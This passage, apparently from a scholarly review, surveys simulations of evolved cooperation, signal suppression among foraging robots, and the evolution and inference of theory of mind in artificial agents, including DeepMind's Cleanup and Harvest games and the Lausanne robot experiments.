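Waibel and colleagues' robots inherited their tendency to share. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead used agents that learn by reinforcement, and evolved part of the reward they learn from. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, used two games in which five players collect apples worth 1 point each:

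- *Cleanup.* Apples grow in a field, but only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up over time, and players have to leave the field to remove it. Cleaning brings no points, so each player does best if someone else does it.
- *Harvest.* Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the orchard is soon empty.

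A game lasts 1,000 steps. Players can also "tag" one another, which costs the tagger 1 point and the other player 50.

Each agent's reward is its own points plus an intrinsic reward, u, that a very small neural network calculates:

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player's recent success, with the agent's own always first. At every step, a player's number shrinks by 2.5% and then goes up by the points the player has just received. The network therefore receives information only about how well each player has been doing, not about waste or trees. The weights v, w and b evolve.

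Suppose evolution produced a network that rewarded the agent with 0.01 times the other players' numbers. When another player ate an apple, the agent would get 0.01 at once and a total of 0.01/(1 − 0.975) = 0.4 as that player's number faded, compared with at least 1 for eating an apple itself. The agent could then get reward from cleaning the water even if it never reached the field.

Wang and colleagues evolved a population of 50 agents. An agent's fitness was its average score in points, excluding the intrinsic reward. Successful agents passed on their reward weights with small random changes. They also passed on everything they had learned, unlike the animals in Ackley and Littman's world.

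The researchers tried two ways of choosing who played together. Random matching drew five agents at random. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. The researchers measured cooperation in Cleanup by how long an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its score was below the average.

They also tried a third arrangement, in which reward networks formed a separate population. In each game, five randomly chosen agents used the same reward network. An agent's policy spread if that agent scored well, while the reward network spread if the five players together scored well.

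| Matching | Reward network | Points in Cleanup | Points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by all five players | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, five players score a total of 400 if they all pick as fast as they can. The shared network did as well as an earlier intrinsic reward that researchers designed by hand, based on people's dislike of inequality.

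### Why random matching fails

A simplified version of Harvest shows the problem. Suppose an agent gives up 10 apples by holding back, and this allows 20 more to grow. The five players share the new apples equally, so the agent gets 4 and loses 6 overall, while each of the others gains 4.

With random matching, restrained and greedy agents have equally restrained groupmates on average. The restrained agents therefore end up with 6 fewer apples than the greedy ones, and reward networks that encourage restraint die out. With assortative matching, restrained agents play together. Each gives up 10 apples and gets back 5 × 4 = 20, so each ends up with 10 more than an agent in a greedy group.

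Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Holding back loses a player 6 and gives the other players a total of 4 × 4 = 16, so selection favors it only if relatedness is above 6/16, or 0.375. Relatedness is zero under random matching but would be close to 1 under perfect sorting, even without family ties. According to *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, theorists widely regard this tendency of similar individuals to interact as the key to the evolution of altruism. A shared reward network solves the problem more directly, because no player can have a greedier reward than the others in its game.

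Sorting agents without a reward network did not help, probably because the agents still learned only from the apples they collected themselves. Cleaning might give an agent better partners in its next game, but that comes too late to affect what it learns in the current one.

The network that evolved in Cleanup was simpler than the one that evolved in Harvest. One of its two units ended up with almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had a strong influence, in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that agents there also needed to keep others from taking too much. If so, a reward that serves the group may include a dislike of others doing too well.

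Wang and colleagues built some of the cooperation into the experiment by scoring the shared networks on the success of the whole group. The result therefore shows what group-level selection can produce, but not that such selection would arise by itself. They compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well. Their ranking in Harvest is a doubtful measure of cooperation, because an agent that is merely bad at finding apples would rank as cooperative. The error bars show differences between agents in a population, not between repeated runs of evolution, so it is hard to know how reliably the same rewards would evolve again.

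A more recent study skips the search for a social reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes agents whose reward is their own payoff plus every other agent's payoff, multiplied by the share of genes the two have in common. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The two players have three of four genes in common. With commonly used payoffs (not necessarily those in the study), the rewards are:

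| Row player, column player | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Reward with similarity ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |

Cooperation now brings more reward whatever the other player does. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a pair's genetic similarity relative to the population average. If any two agents in the population typically had three of four genes in common, their relatedness would be zero, and selection would still favour defectors even though agents would get more reward by cooperating.

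### Lights near food and poison

Before the altruism experiment, the Lausanne group studied whether robots would evolve to signal to one another about food. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Food and poison both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each time step it spent at the food and lost a point for each one at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the other robots could see.

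The light used no energy, but attracting others to food could keep a robot from feeding, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Floreano and colleagues evolved 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations, starting from random networks. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose lights they had disabled.

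| Colony members | Selection | Colony score compared with no lights | Where robots signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Best individuals | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Away from food |

Either high relatedness or selection between colonies was enough for useful signals to evolve. When whole colonies succeed or fail together, a robot that gives up its place at the food isn't at a disadvantage to its neighbours. Signals were strongest when both conditions were present. Among the populations that signalled near poison, clones selected by colony lit up for 82.3% of the time they detected it, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony.

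The meaning of the light depended on each population's history. Robots that signalled near food evolved to approach blue light, and those that signalled near poison mostly evolved to avoid it. With clones and colony selection, populations that signalled food scored higher on average (259.6) than those that signalled poison (197.0), but no population switched between the two systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse.

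When unrelated robots competed individually, they tended to emit blue light far from the food. Robots in 17 of the 20 populations were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues think this attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so following it helped them find food. Lighting up elsewhere could then draw competitors away.

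### Going dark near food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this last case more closely, again with 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, individual selection, 500 generations and 20 repeats. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of food. A robot's camera covered four quarters of its surroundings, which they ranked from most to least blue. They then calculated how often the food lay in each rank and turned these proportions, p₁ to p₄, into an index:

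I = (H_max − H)/H_max, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the uncertainty about where the food is, and its maximum, H_max, is ln 4, or 1.39. The index is 0 if blue light gives no information about the food's location and 1 if it predicts the location perfectly.

At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, the index rose to about 0.12 at generation 16. It would have that value if the food were in the bluest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and equally often in each of the other three. Robots evolved to approach blue light, so flashing at the food attracted a crowd, which put the robot that flashed at a disadvantage. The index fell steeply until about generation 46, and from generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

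But the robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted blue light near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain this as a balance between selection and mutation. As blue light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so emitting it near food attracted fewer competitors and did the robot less harm. Selection against emitting light there became too weak to remove every new mutation that caused it.

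A later experiment supports the idea that robots go dark because others respond to their lights. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, the same three researchers compared normal robots with robots that were blind to blue light, at five levels of relatedness. Among normal robots, lights became a more reliable guide to food as relatedness increased. Unrelated normal robots produced less reliable lights than unrelated blind ones, whose lights could not attract other robots and so did not affect their success.

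### Rewarded for helping, or built to help

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, evolution changes what an agent finds rewarding, and the agent learns how to get it. The robots in the Lausanne experiments have no reward and don't learn, so evolution changes only what they do. The resulting behavior can look the same to an observer. For example, a player cleaning the water and a robot flashing beside food both help their group while putting themselves at some disadvantage.

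The robots and the Cleanup agents should differ when the way to help changes. Suppose apples in Cleanup depended on someone opening a gate instead of on clean water. An agent whose reward rises when others eat could learn to open the gate. A robot that has evolved to flash blue near food would keep flashing blue even if its colony could see only green, and its lineage would have to evolve a new signal. Wang and colleagues did not test their agents this way, but it would be a good check on whether an agent pursues other agents' success or has just learned to clean.

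Neither kind of agent needs to work out what others want or believe. Wang and colleagues' agents receive one another's recent rewards as exact numbers. The researchers suggest replacing these numbers with signals more like a smile or a frown, which could be unclear or deceptive.

The Lausanne controllers are simpler still. In the 2007 version, ten inputs connect directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light. The light goes on if

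w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ > 0

where each x is a sensor reading and each w is an inherited weight. Suppose the red light ahead has a reading of 1 and a weight of 0.3, the food sensor has a weight of −0.8, and the other inputs are zero. Away from the food, the sum is 0.3 and the light is on. On the food, the sum is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the light goes off. A single negative weight is enough to hide the food.

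The robot would turn off its light in the same way if it were alone in the arena. This behavior evolved because other robots crowded out its ancestors' competitors that flashed at the food, not because the controller represents other robots.

### What would show deception

National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* described the 2009 experiment as deception, a stronger term than "information suppression", which the researchers used in their own title. A robot that turns off its light withholds information, while one that lights up away from food gives misleading information. Floreano and colleagues call the second behaviour deceptive, which is reasonable if the word covers any signal that evolved because it misleads others. In the full sense, though, a deceiver tries to make someone else believe something false, and so has to represent what the other believes.

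To test for this, experimenters could vary what a rival knows and wants while keeping the food and the rival's position the same. For example, a robot might find food at one of two sites while a rival waits nearby:

- *Change what the rival has seen.* If the rival watched the food arrive, going dark is pointless. If a screen blocked its view, going dark is useful.
- *Change what the rival wants.* A robot has no reason to hide food from a rival that needs only water.
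- *Change how the rival interprets the signal.* If the robot sees that this rival avoids blue light, it should light up at the food and go dark elsewhere.

If all of these cases occurred during selection, evolution could produce a separate reflex for each. The experimenters would therefore have to hold some combinations back until the test. If a robot misled its rival correctly in those new cases, and stopped when the rival could not see its light, its behavior would be hard to explain as a list of reflexes.

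The 2007 controllers could not pass the test. Their inputs don't show what another robot has seen, and their only memory, of having touched food or poison, fades by half in about 0.7 seconds.

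## When natural selection favours modelling other minds

The robots that stopped signalling near food needed only one negative weight to do it, and no model of their rivals. Some animal behaviour that looks like mind-reading may have an equally simple cause. *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition* (van der Vaart and Verbrugge, 2008) describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The low-ranking animal could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Low-ranking chimpanzees generally went for the hidden piece. They may have worked out what the dominant could see, or they may have had an inborn preference for eating behind barriers, or learned that they lose less food there.

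### What mind-reading has to beat

The barrier rule needs one cue and one response. To make the same choice by theory of mind, a chimpanzee would need at least four capacities:

- *Representing the world.* She has to keep track of where both pieces of food are.
- *Representing another's representation.* She has to register that the dominant has its own picture of the scene, with only one piece of food in it.
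- *Attributing wants.* She has to expect the dominant to go for food that it sees.
- *Keeping the two minds apart.* She knows about both pieces, and must not assume that the dominant does too.

This machinery uses energy. McNally, Brown and Jackson (*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, 2012) note that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge simulated grazing animals whose evolved if-then rules also use energy. A grazer uses 1 unit per time step to stay alive, 0.1 for each rule it has and 0.2 for each clause it checks. One extra rule with three clauses can therefore add 0.7 units per step.

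Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barrier rule leads to the right choice in 80% of encounters and mind-reading in 95%, and that a right choice brings 10 units of energy. Mind-reading then brings an extra 1.5 units per encounter, and it can spread only if the extra machinery uses less than that between encounters. If the rule is already right 95% of the time, mind-reading brings no extra energy. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, report that Stahl reached a similar conclusion in an early evolutionary model, where agents that made the right choice did as well as smart ones.

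Simple rules do worse when new situations keep appearing. *The Evolution of 'Theory of Mind'*, an economic analysis from 2012, models a world where the set of games agents might play keeps growing. It compares agents that adapt to each game separately, through repeated exposure, with agents that attribute preferences to others, and finds that the second kind have a clear advantage. For example, suppose a rival chooses between pairs of foods, and an eleventh food is added to the original ten. An agent with a separate rule for each pair must learn ten new rules. If the rival ranks foods consistently, an agent that already knows its ranking of the first ten needs at most four well-chosen observations to place the new one.

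### Invading a ring of ten agents

Noble, Hebbron and colleagues (2010), in *Selection pressures for a theory-of-mind faculty in artificial agents*, tested when theory of mind would spread. Ten agents live on a ring of ten locations, and each can see only its own location and the two next to it. An agent's payoff depends on how many others are at its location. Company raises the payoff in cooperative worlds, as in group hunting, and lowers it in competitive worlds, as when animals share a limited food supply. The payoffs change from time to time.

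The researchers wrote four kinds of agent, each adding something to the one before. They tested whether a mutant of one kind could invade a population of the kind before it, and whether a simpler mutant could invade a population of more complex agents.

| Agent | What it can do | When it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Respond to what it sees now | (Starting point) |
| Mapping | Remember places it can't see | In a broad range of worlds |
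| First-order theory of mind | Also track what other agents know | Only under strong competition, and alongside mapping agents |
| Second-order theory of mind or above | Also track what others think it is thinking | Weakly favoured, even under strong competition |

A small example shows why competition could favour a mixture of mapping agents and mind-readers. Suppose four agents share two locations, with 10 units of food at A and 6 at B. If all four are mapping agents, they remember that A is better and go there, so each gets 2.5 units. If one is a mind-reader instead, it foresees the crowd and goes to B, where it gets all 6 units, while the other three get 3.3 each. If two are mind-readers and both go to B, they get 3 each and the two mapping agents get 5 each, so mind-reading has an advantage here only while it is rare.

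In the cooperative worlds, agents that pursued their own payoffs already produced good results for everyone, so modelling other minds added little. Noble and colleagues conclude that explanations that trace theory of mind to cooperative hunting look weak. Mapping agents had an advantage only if the world was larger than an agent could see at once, and first-order theory of mind did best at intermediate population sizes.

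### Learning a partner's hidden state

Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2013), in *Evolution of Social Representation in Neural Networks*, tried to evolve mind-reading from scratch, whereas Noble and colleagues had programmed it in. Their agents interact in pairs, with one acting and the other predicting. The actor chooses an action based on the state of the environment, which both agents see, and on its own "mental state", which the predictor cannot see. Environment, mental state and action are each a string of three bits, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of environment and mental state. At the start of each run, the computer randomly assigns a best action to each combination.

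An actor scores well if its action is close to the best one, and a predictor scores well if its prediction is close to what the actor does. After each prediction, the predictor finds out what the actor did, and then the environment changes. Suppose the actor's first action is one that only mental states 010 and 110 would produce in that environment, and its second action rules out 010, leaving 110. A predictor that has inherited knowledge of all 64 combinations of mental state and environment can work out what the actor will do in the other six environments.

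The networks could evolve special connections that controlled how much other connections changed, so selection could shape how they learned. In a representative successful run of 500,000 generations, the final average scores were 0.971 for acting and 0.974 for predicting, out of 1. A predictor that could not learn would have scored at most 0.12. Some runs failed, but the successful networks could predict actions in environments where they had not yet seen their partner act. Arnold and colleagues concluded that these agents had a primitive first-order theory of mind, and left the search for the representation inside the network to later work.

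*Using Second Order Learning to Evolve Social Representation (Theory of Mind)* (2015) reports that search. In one set of experiments, the partner's mental state stayed the same throughout an interaction, as in the 2013 study, and in the other it changed frequently, one bit at a time. When the state kept changing, individual connections came to specialise in individual bits of it, and the researchers could read from them what the network had inferred. They found no such connections when the state stayed constant.

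Arnold and colleagues argue in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation* (2015) that selection for behaviour alone favours the simplest wiring, which often doesn't include a tidy internal model. But if one hidden bit flips, the partner may act differently in all eight environments. A network with a connection for that bit needs to change only that connection, instead of the many it would otherwise have to adjust. Selection for fast relearning can therefore favour a representation even though selection never acts on it directly. They add that this works only if the gain from easier learning outweighs the disadvantage of the extra machinery.

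So the 2013 networks could predict a partner well, probably without a separable representation of its mind. The mental state in these experiments is also closer to a desire than to a belief. Both agents always see the true state of the environment, so the partner is never mistaken about it, unlike Maxi, who is wrong about where his chocolate is.

### A game that rewards waiting

Lenaerts and colleagues used the centipede game to study how many levels of reasoning about another player's reasoning are advantageous. Two players take turns, and each can either take 80% of a pot of money, which ends the game and leaves 20% for the other player, or postpone, which doubles the pot. The pot starts at 0.50. If nobody has taken by the end of step 4, it doubles once more and Player 1 gets the larger share.

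| The game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

A perfectly rational player reasons backwards from the end. At step 4, Player 2 would take, preferring 3.20 to 1.60. Player 1 foresees this and would take at step 3. By the same reasoning, Player 2 would take at step 2, so Player 1 takes at step 1. The players end up sharing 0.50 when they could have shared 8.00. In most experiments, people stop between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

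In the model, each agent inherits two numbers. One, t, is a starting belief about the earliest step at which a player will take, with 5 meaning never. The other, k, is the number of steps of reasoning it does about the other player. An agent with k = 0 simply acts on t. Suppose Alice is Player 1, with t = 3 and k = 2:

1. Alice assumes that Bob has the same starting belief as she does but reasons one step less, and that he thinks she doesn't reason at all.
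2. An Alice who didn't reason would take at step 3, which would leave Bob with 0.40.
3. Bob would therefore take at step 2, for 0.80.
4. That would leave Alice with 0.20, so she takes at step 1 and gets 0.40.

Agents can also make mistakes. Each step of reasoning has probability ε of giving an answer that is one step too early or too late. If Alice wrongly concludes that Bob will wait until step 3 or later, she sees no gain in changing her original plan and postpones at step 1.

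Lenaerts and colleagues let all 25 combinations of five beliefs and five levels of reasoning compete in a population of 500. They chose the error rate and strength of selection that best matched how people play, which gave an error rate of about 19%. Most agents then evolved to reason about others, usually two steps deep. Very few went beyond three steps, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The agents also evolved to be optimists, who started out believing that others would wait longer than they themselves did.

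### Why mistakes help

The payoffs suggest why errors matter. At step 3, Player 1 can take 1.60. If she postpones, she gets 0.80 if Player 2 takes at step 4 and 6.40 if he doesn't. With q as the probability that he takes, postponing is better when

0.80q + 6.40(1 − q) > 1.60

which is true when q is below 6/7. A chance of more than one in seven that Player 2 will fail to take is enough to make waiting worthwhile. Because the pot doubles each time, the same threshold applies at step 1, and at step 2 for Player 2. Among agents that never make mistakes, each gains by taking just before the other, until everyone takes at once. Among agents that do, a patient agent sometimes reaches a much larger pot.

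Lenaerts and colleagues compared agents that take immediately without reasoning with agents that start by believing nobody ever takes and reason three steps from there. When ε was 6% or less, selection always favoured the immediate takers. Between 6% and 12%, either kind could persist once it was common enough, though the immediate takers needed a smaller share of the population to win. Above 12%, the reasoners had the advantage. In a version of the game where the pot doesn't grow, agents that took early without reasoning were the most common at the settings that best matched human play.

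The result depends heavily on one assumption about how agents reason. In the version just described, an agent changes its plan only if moving one step earlier would bring it more money. When Lenaerts and colleagues tried two other procedures, the settings that best matched human play favoured agents that reasoned one step or not at all, and strong selection left only agents that took the money immediately. The close match with human behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the settings to produce it.

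Alice also lacks the fourth capacity. She assumes that Bob has less reasoning ability than she does, but always that he shares her starting belief, a limitation that Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge. The model therefore shows selection for a limited depth of strategic reasoning more than for tracking beliefs that differ from one's own.

### Good bargains that take too long

Verbrugge proposed that theory of mind evolved in people because of situations that mix cooperation with competition. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. To do well, each needs to know what the other would accept.

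Much of the support comes from simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in Groningen, reviewed in Berends's (2024) master's-level graduation project, *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*. In two-agent competitive games, first- and second-order theory of mind helped, but higher orders added little. In a cooperative game, either order helped pairs learn to communicate sooner. In a negotiation game, first-order agents kept talks from stalling but did not necessarily do better than agents with no theory of mind. Second-order agents found the best deal the other side would accept, and in one study even fourth-order theory of mind increased an agent's gain.

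Berends tested whether these advantages hold in an evolving population. Agents with zero-, first- or second-order theory of mind had to trade with one another for the resources they needed. An agent that failed to get them died, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent replaced it, occasionally with a different order of theory of mind. In one experiment, agents treated all partners alike. In another, they remembered what they had learned about each partner and refused to negotiate with incompatible ones.

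Theory of mind again helped agents within a negotiation, but in both experiments the agents without it outlasted those with it. Agents with theory of mind took much longer to reach an agreement, so they more often failed to collect enough resources in time and eventually died out. For instance, an agent that gets 3 units per deal and needs 5 steps to agree collects 60 units in 100 steps, while one that gets 4 units per deal but needs 10 steps collects only 40.

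The pairwise studies and the population study therefore have similar findings about what happens in a negotiation, but differ on whether using theory of mind is worth the time. An advantage in pairs may also fail to spread for another reason. In one of the pairwise studies, the partners of first- and second-order agents benefited too. If those partners have no theory of mind, they get some of the benefit without the delay of using it, which helps them compete.

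These results count against the idea that any need to negotiate will favour mind-reading, but they don't rule out the mixed-motive hypothesis. The outcome should depend on how urgently agents need resources, because a better deal is worth waiting for if there is time. Berends didn't include agents that reason above second order, so the population study can't show whether the gain from fourth-order reasoning would persist.

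### Larger networks in cooperative groups

McNally and colleagues studied selection for intelligence more generally. They evolved neural networks that played two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which each player cooperates or defects. The snowdrift game resembles two drivers stuck in the snow. Each would rather let the other dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck.

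Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. It could evolve up to ten processing nodes and ten memory nodes, and every node reduced its fitness. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, with populations of 50 evolving for 50,000 generations.

Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single encounter (zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in this version of the snowdrift game). At that point the population contains some cooperators and many cheats, so a network benefits from telling them apart. Some networks evolved to defect only after their partner had defected at least twice. Others, called "false cooperators", began by cooperating and then switched to defecting. Some of these strategies in turn favoured larger networks that could outperform them. In the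 prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation fell as networks grew, although the highest levels of cooperation rose.

A larger network does not necessarily have a theory of mind. A network that copies its partner's last move needs some memory but no representation of what the partner wants or believes. One that stops cooperating after repeated defections might only be keeping a running total. McNally and colleagues count nodes to measure a network's potential for complex behaviour, much as biologists compare the sizes of animals' brains. To show that a network modelled its partner, they would have needed to analyse its connections, as Arnold and colleagues did with their own networks.

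Their results may also help explain why close relatives can cooperate without much intelligence. Among clones, as in Waibel and colleagues' robots, selection can favour helping everyone, so individuals do not need to tell cooperators from cheats.

### Competition, cooperation or both

Berends sets out three rival explanations of why people evolved theory of mind: competition (the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis), cooperation (the Vygotskian hypothesis), and situations that involve both (the mixed-motive hypothesis). Noble and colleagues' ring supports the Machiavellian hypothesis. So does *Theory of Mind* (2014), in which Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau asked whether the limits on human mind-reading might be adaptive. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, Devaine and colleagues found that sophisticated mind-readers benefit from competitive games but not from cooperative ones.

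The best recent evidence for cooperation comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief, B, that the other has the same values as itself:

utility = own payoff + B × other's payoff

Suppose the Reciprocator can give up 1 unit so that another agent gains 3. The utility of giving is −1 + 3B, so it gives whenever B is above 1/3. B starts at 0.5, so the Reciprocator gives at first. If the other agent refuses to give, B falls, but it falls less if the refusal could be a response to an earlier refusal by the Reciprocator. Making that distinction requires second-order theory of mind, because it depends on what the other agent believes about the Reciprocator.

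In populations where every encounter was a new game, with different options and payoffs, these agents did well against purely selfish and purely generous ones as long as agents met often enough or could watch one another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also beat simple rules such as repeating a move that has just succeeded, across most of the game lengths and error rates the researchers tried.

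Noble and colleagues found that cooperative worlds don't favour mind-reading. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' result seems to contradict this because the two groups mean different things by cooperation. On the ring, agents that look after themselves also help the others. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games, an agent gives up some of its own reward to help a partner who may not return the help, so it matters what the partner values. Many people would call those games mixed-motive, like the prisoner's dilemma. It may therefore be more useful to sort environments by how often an agent's best action depends on something hidden in another's mind than by how competitive they are.

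Supporters of the mixed-motive hypothesis also point out that other primates compete and cooperate, yet show no sign of higher-order theory of mind, so something else must have been different for humans. This is fairly weak evidence, because some other primates also form alliances and return favours, which involve mixed motives.

### Building in the faculty or the reward

Most of these simulations show whether theory of mind spreads once it exists, but reveal little about how it could arise. Noble, Lenaerts, Berends, Kleiman-Weiner and their colleagues all wrote their agents' reasoning procedures themselves. In Berends's population, a single mutation could give an agent theory of mind. A real lineage would have to acquire it through intermediate stages, each useful or at least harmless. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge made this objection in 2008, arguing that no single variable can capture the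 ability to reason about mental states and that modellers would have to let the reasoning itself evolve.

They proposed doing so with if-then rules. A rule such as "if you see another agent, hide your food" links a cue directly to an action. A lineage could also evolve a rule such as "if an agent is facing you, it sees you", whose conclusion other rules could use. Researchers could read the rules and check whether they referred to what others see, which is much harder with a neural network. The prototype allowed only rules that linked cues directly to actions, so theory of mind could not have evolved in it.

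Arnold and colleagues let the mechanism evolve, but they rewarded their agents directly for accurate predictions. In nature, a correct prediction is useful only if it leads to a better action, and a simple rule might lead to the same action with fewer resources. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge suggested evolving one population that has to hide food and another that has to cooperate to get it, then comparing how much each evolves to represent other minds. To avoid predetermining the result, the experimenters would have to reward agents only for the food they got and make simple rules available from the start.

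## Working out what another agent wants from what it does

A mind-reader has to infer mental states from behaviour whatever selection pressure produced it, as Arnold and colleagues' predictors did. Researchers have tried several methods of doing this, which differ in how much the observer has to assume at the start.

### Evolving a copy of another robot's controller

In 2009, Kim and Lipson, in *Towards a “Theory of Mind” in Simulated Robots*, described a simulated robot that works out another robot's controller by watching where it drives. The watched robot, the actor, has two light sensors and a small neural network that turns their readings into a speed and a steering angle. The observer cannot see this network. The procedure has four steps:

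1. *The actor evolves.* Selection acts on a population of 20 networks for up to 50 generations and favours those that bring the robot close to a light. The resulting robot reaches the light by a curved path.
2. *The observer explains.* It watches the actor drive, then evolves 20 candidate networks of its own. A candidate is fitter the more closely its path from the same starting point would match the actor's, judged by the change in position at each time step.
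3. *The observer experiments.* It searches for a new position for the light where its best candidates predict very different paths, puts the light there and watches again. It then returns to step 2 with one more path to explain.
4. *The observer exploits.* It uses its model to choose a position for the light that will lead the actor into a trap.

The third step keeps the observer from collecting uninformative paths. Suppose one candidate steers by the difference between the two sensors, while another does the same but veers left in dim light. Both predict the same path when the light is close, but moving it far away shows which is wrong.

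In the run Kim and Lipson illustrate, the candidates' paths were almost random at first but closely resembled the actor's after eleven observations. The reconstructed network had different weights from the actor's but produced similar speeds and steering angles for most sensor readings.

They compared this observer with one that assumed the actor would drive straight to the light. Each observer tried to lure the actor to 100 trap positions. The table gives the average error, based on the actor's distance from the trap, with its standard error.

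| Simulated world | Straight line | Best single network | Five best networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX simulator | 5.93 ± 0.54 | 3.87 ± 0.69 | 1.10 ± 0.28 |
| PhysX, with an actor that senses and avoids the trap | 18.21 ± 2.60 | 18.29 ± 2.72 | 11.97 ± 2.24 |
| EnKi simulator | 10.75 ± 1.26 | 0.89 ± 0.30 | 29.08 ± 5.75 |

Kim and Lipson's own figures don't support their claim that the error was substantially lower than the baseline in all cases. A single network was no better than a straight line when the actor could sense the trap, and in EnKi five networks together had nearly three times the error of a straight line. In each world one version of the observer beat the baseline, but it wasn't always the same one, and there would be no way to know beforehand which to use.

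The observer ends up with a working copy of the actor's controller, but no part of the copy represents a goal of reaching light. The copy predicts what the actor will do with its current body and sensors. If the actor does pursue light and someone gives it different wheels, it may learn another way to get there, and the old copy will be of little use. An observer that had inferred the goal could still predict where the actor would end up.

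### Inferring wants and beliefs together

Another approach starts from a list of possible wants and asks how likely each one would be to produce the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how likely each want was beforehand:

P(want | action) = P(action | want) × P(want) / P(action)

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be hungry or thirsty, and it drives past a water station without stopping. A hungry robot would do this with probability 0.8 and a thirsty one with probability 0.1. The chance that it is hungry is now

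(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

But if the robot did not know the station was there, it would pass with probability 0.8 whether it was hungry or thirsty. The chance of hunger is then 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, the same as before, so the observer has learned nothing about what the robot wants.

Usually the observer doesn't know what the robot knows either, so it must consider four possibilities: hungry or thirsty, each with or without knowledge of the station. If all four are equally likely beforehand, then after the robot passes the station, "thirsty and knew" has a probability of 0.04 and the other three have 0.32 each, so hunger is only 64% likely. Passing the water also makes it less likely that the robot knew about it.

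| Chance beforehand that it knew | Chance that it is hungry, after it passes | Chance that it knew, after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |
| 10% | 52% | 6% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% |

So an observer can infer what the robot wants from an action only to the extent that the observer has some idea of what it believes, and vice versa. An experiment can help separate the two. In the 50% case, suppose the observer switches on a lamp above the station, so that the robot certainly knows about the station, and the robot turns back. If a thirsty robot would turn back with probability 0.9 and a hungry one with probability 0.2, the chance that the robot is thirsty rises from 36% to 72%.

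Inferring an agent's wants and beliefs together can show that it wants something that isn't there. If a robot passes the water, looks into an empty bay and comes back to drink, it probably wanted something else more and thought the bay might contain it.

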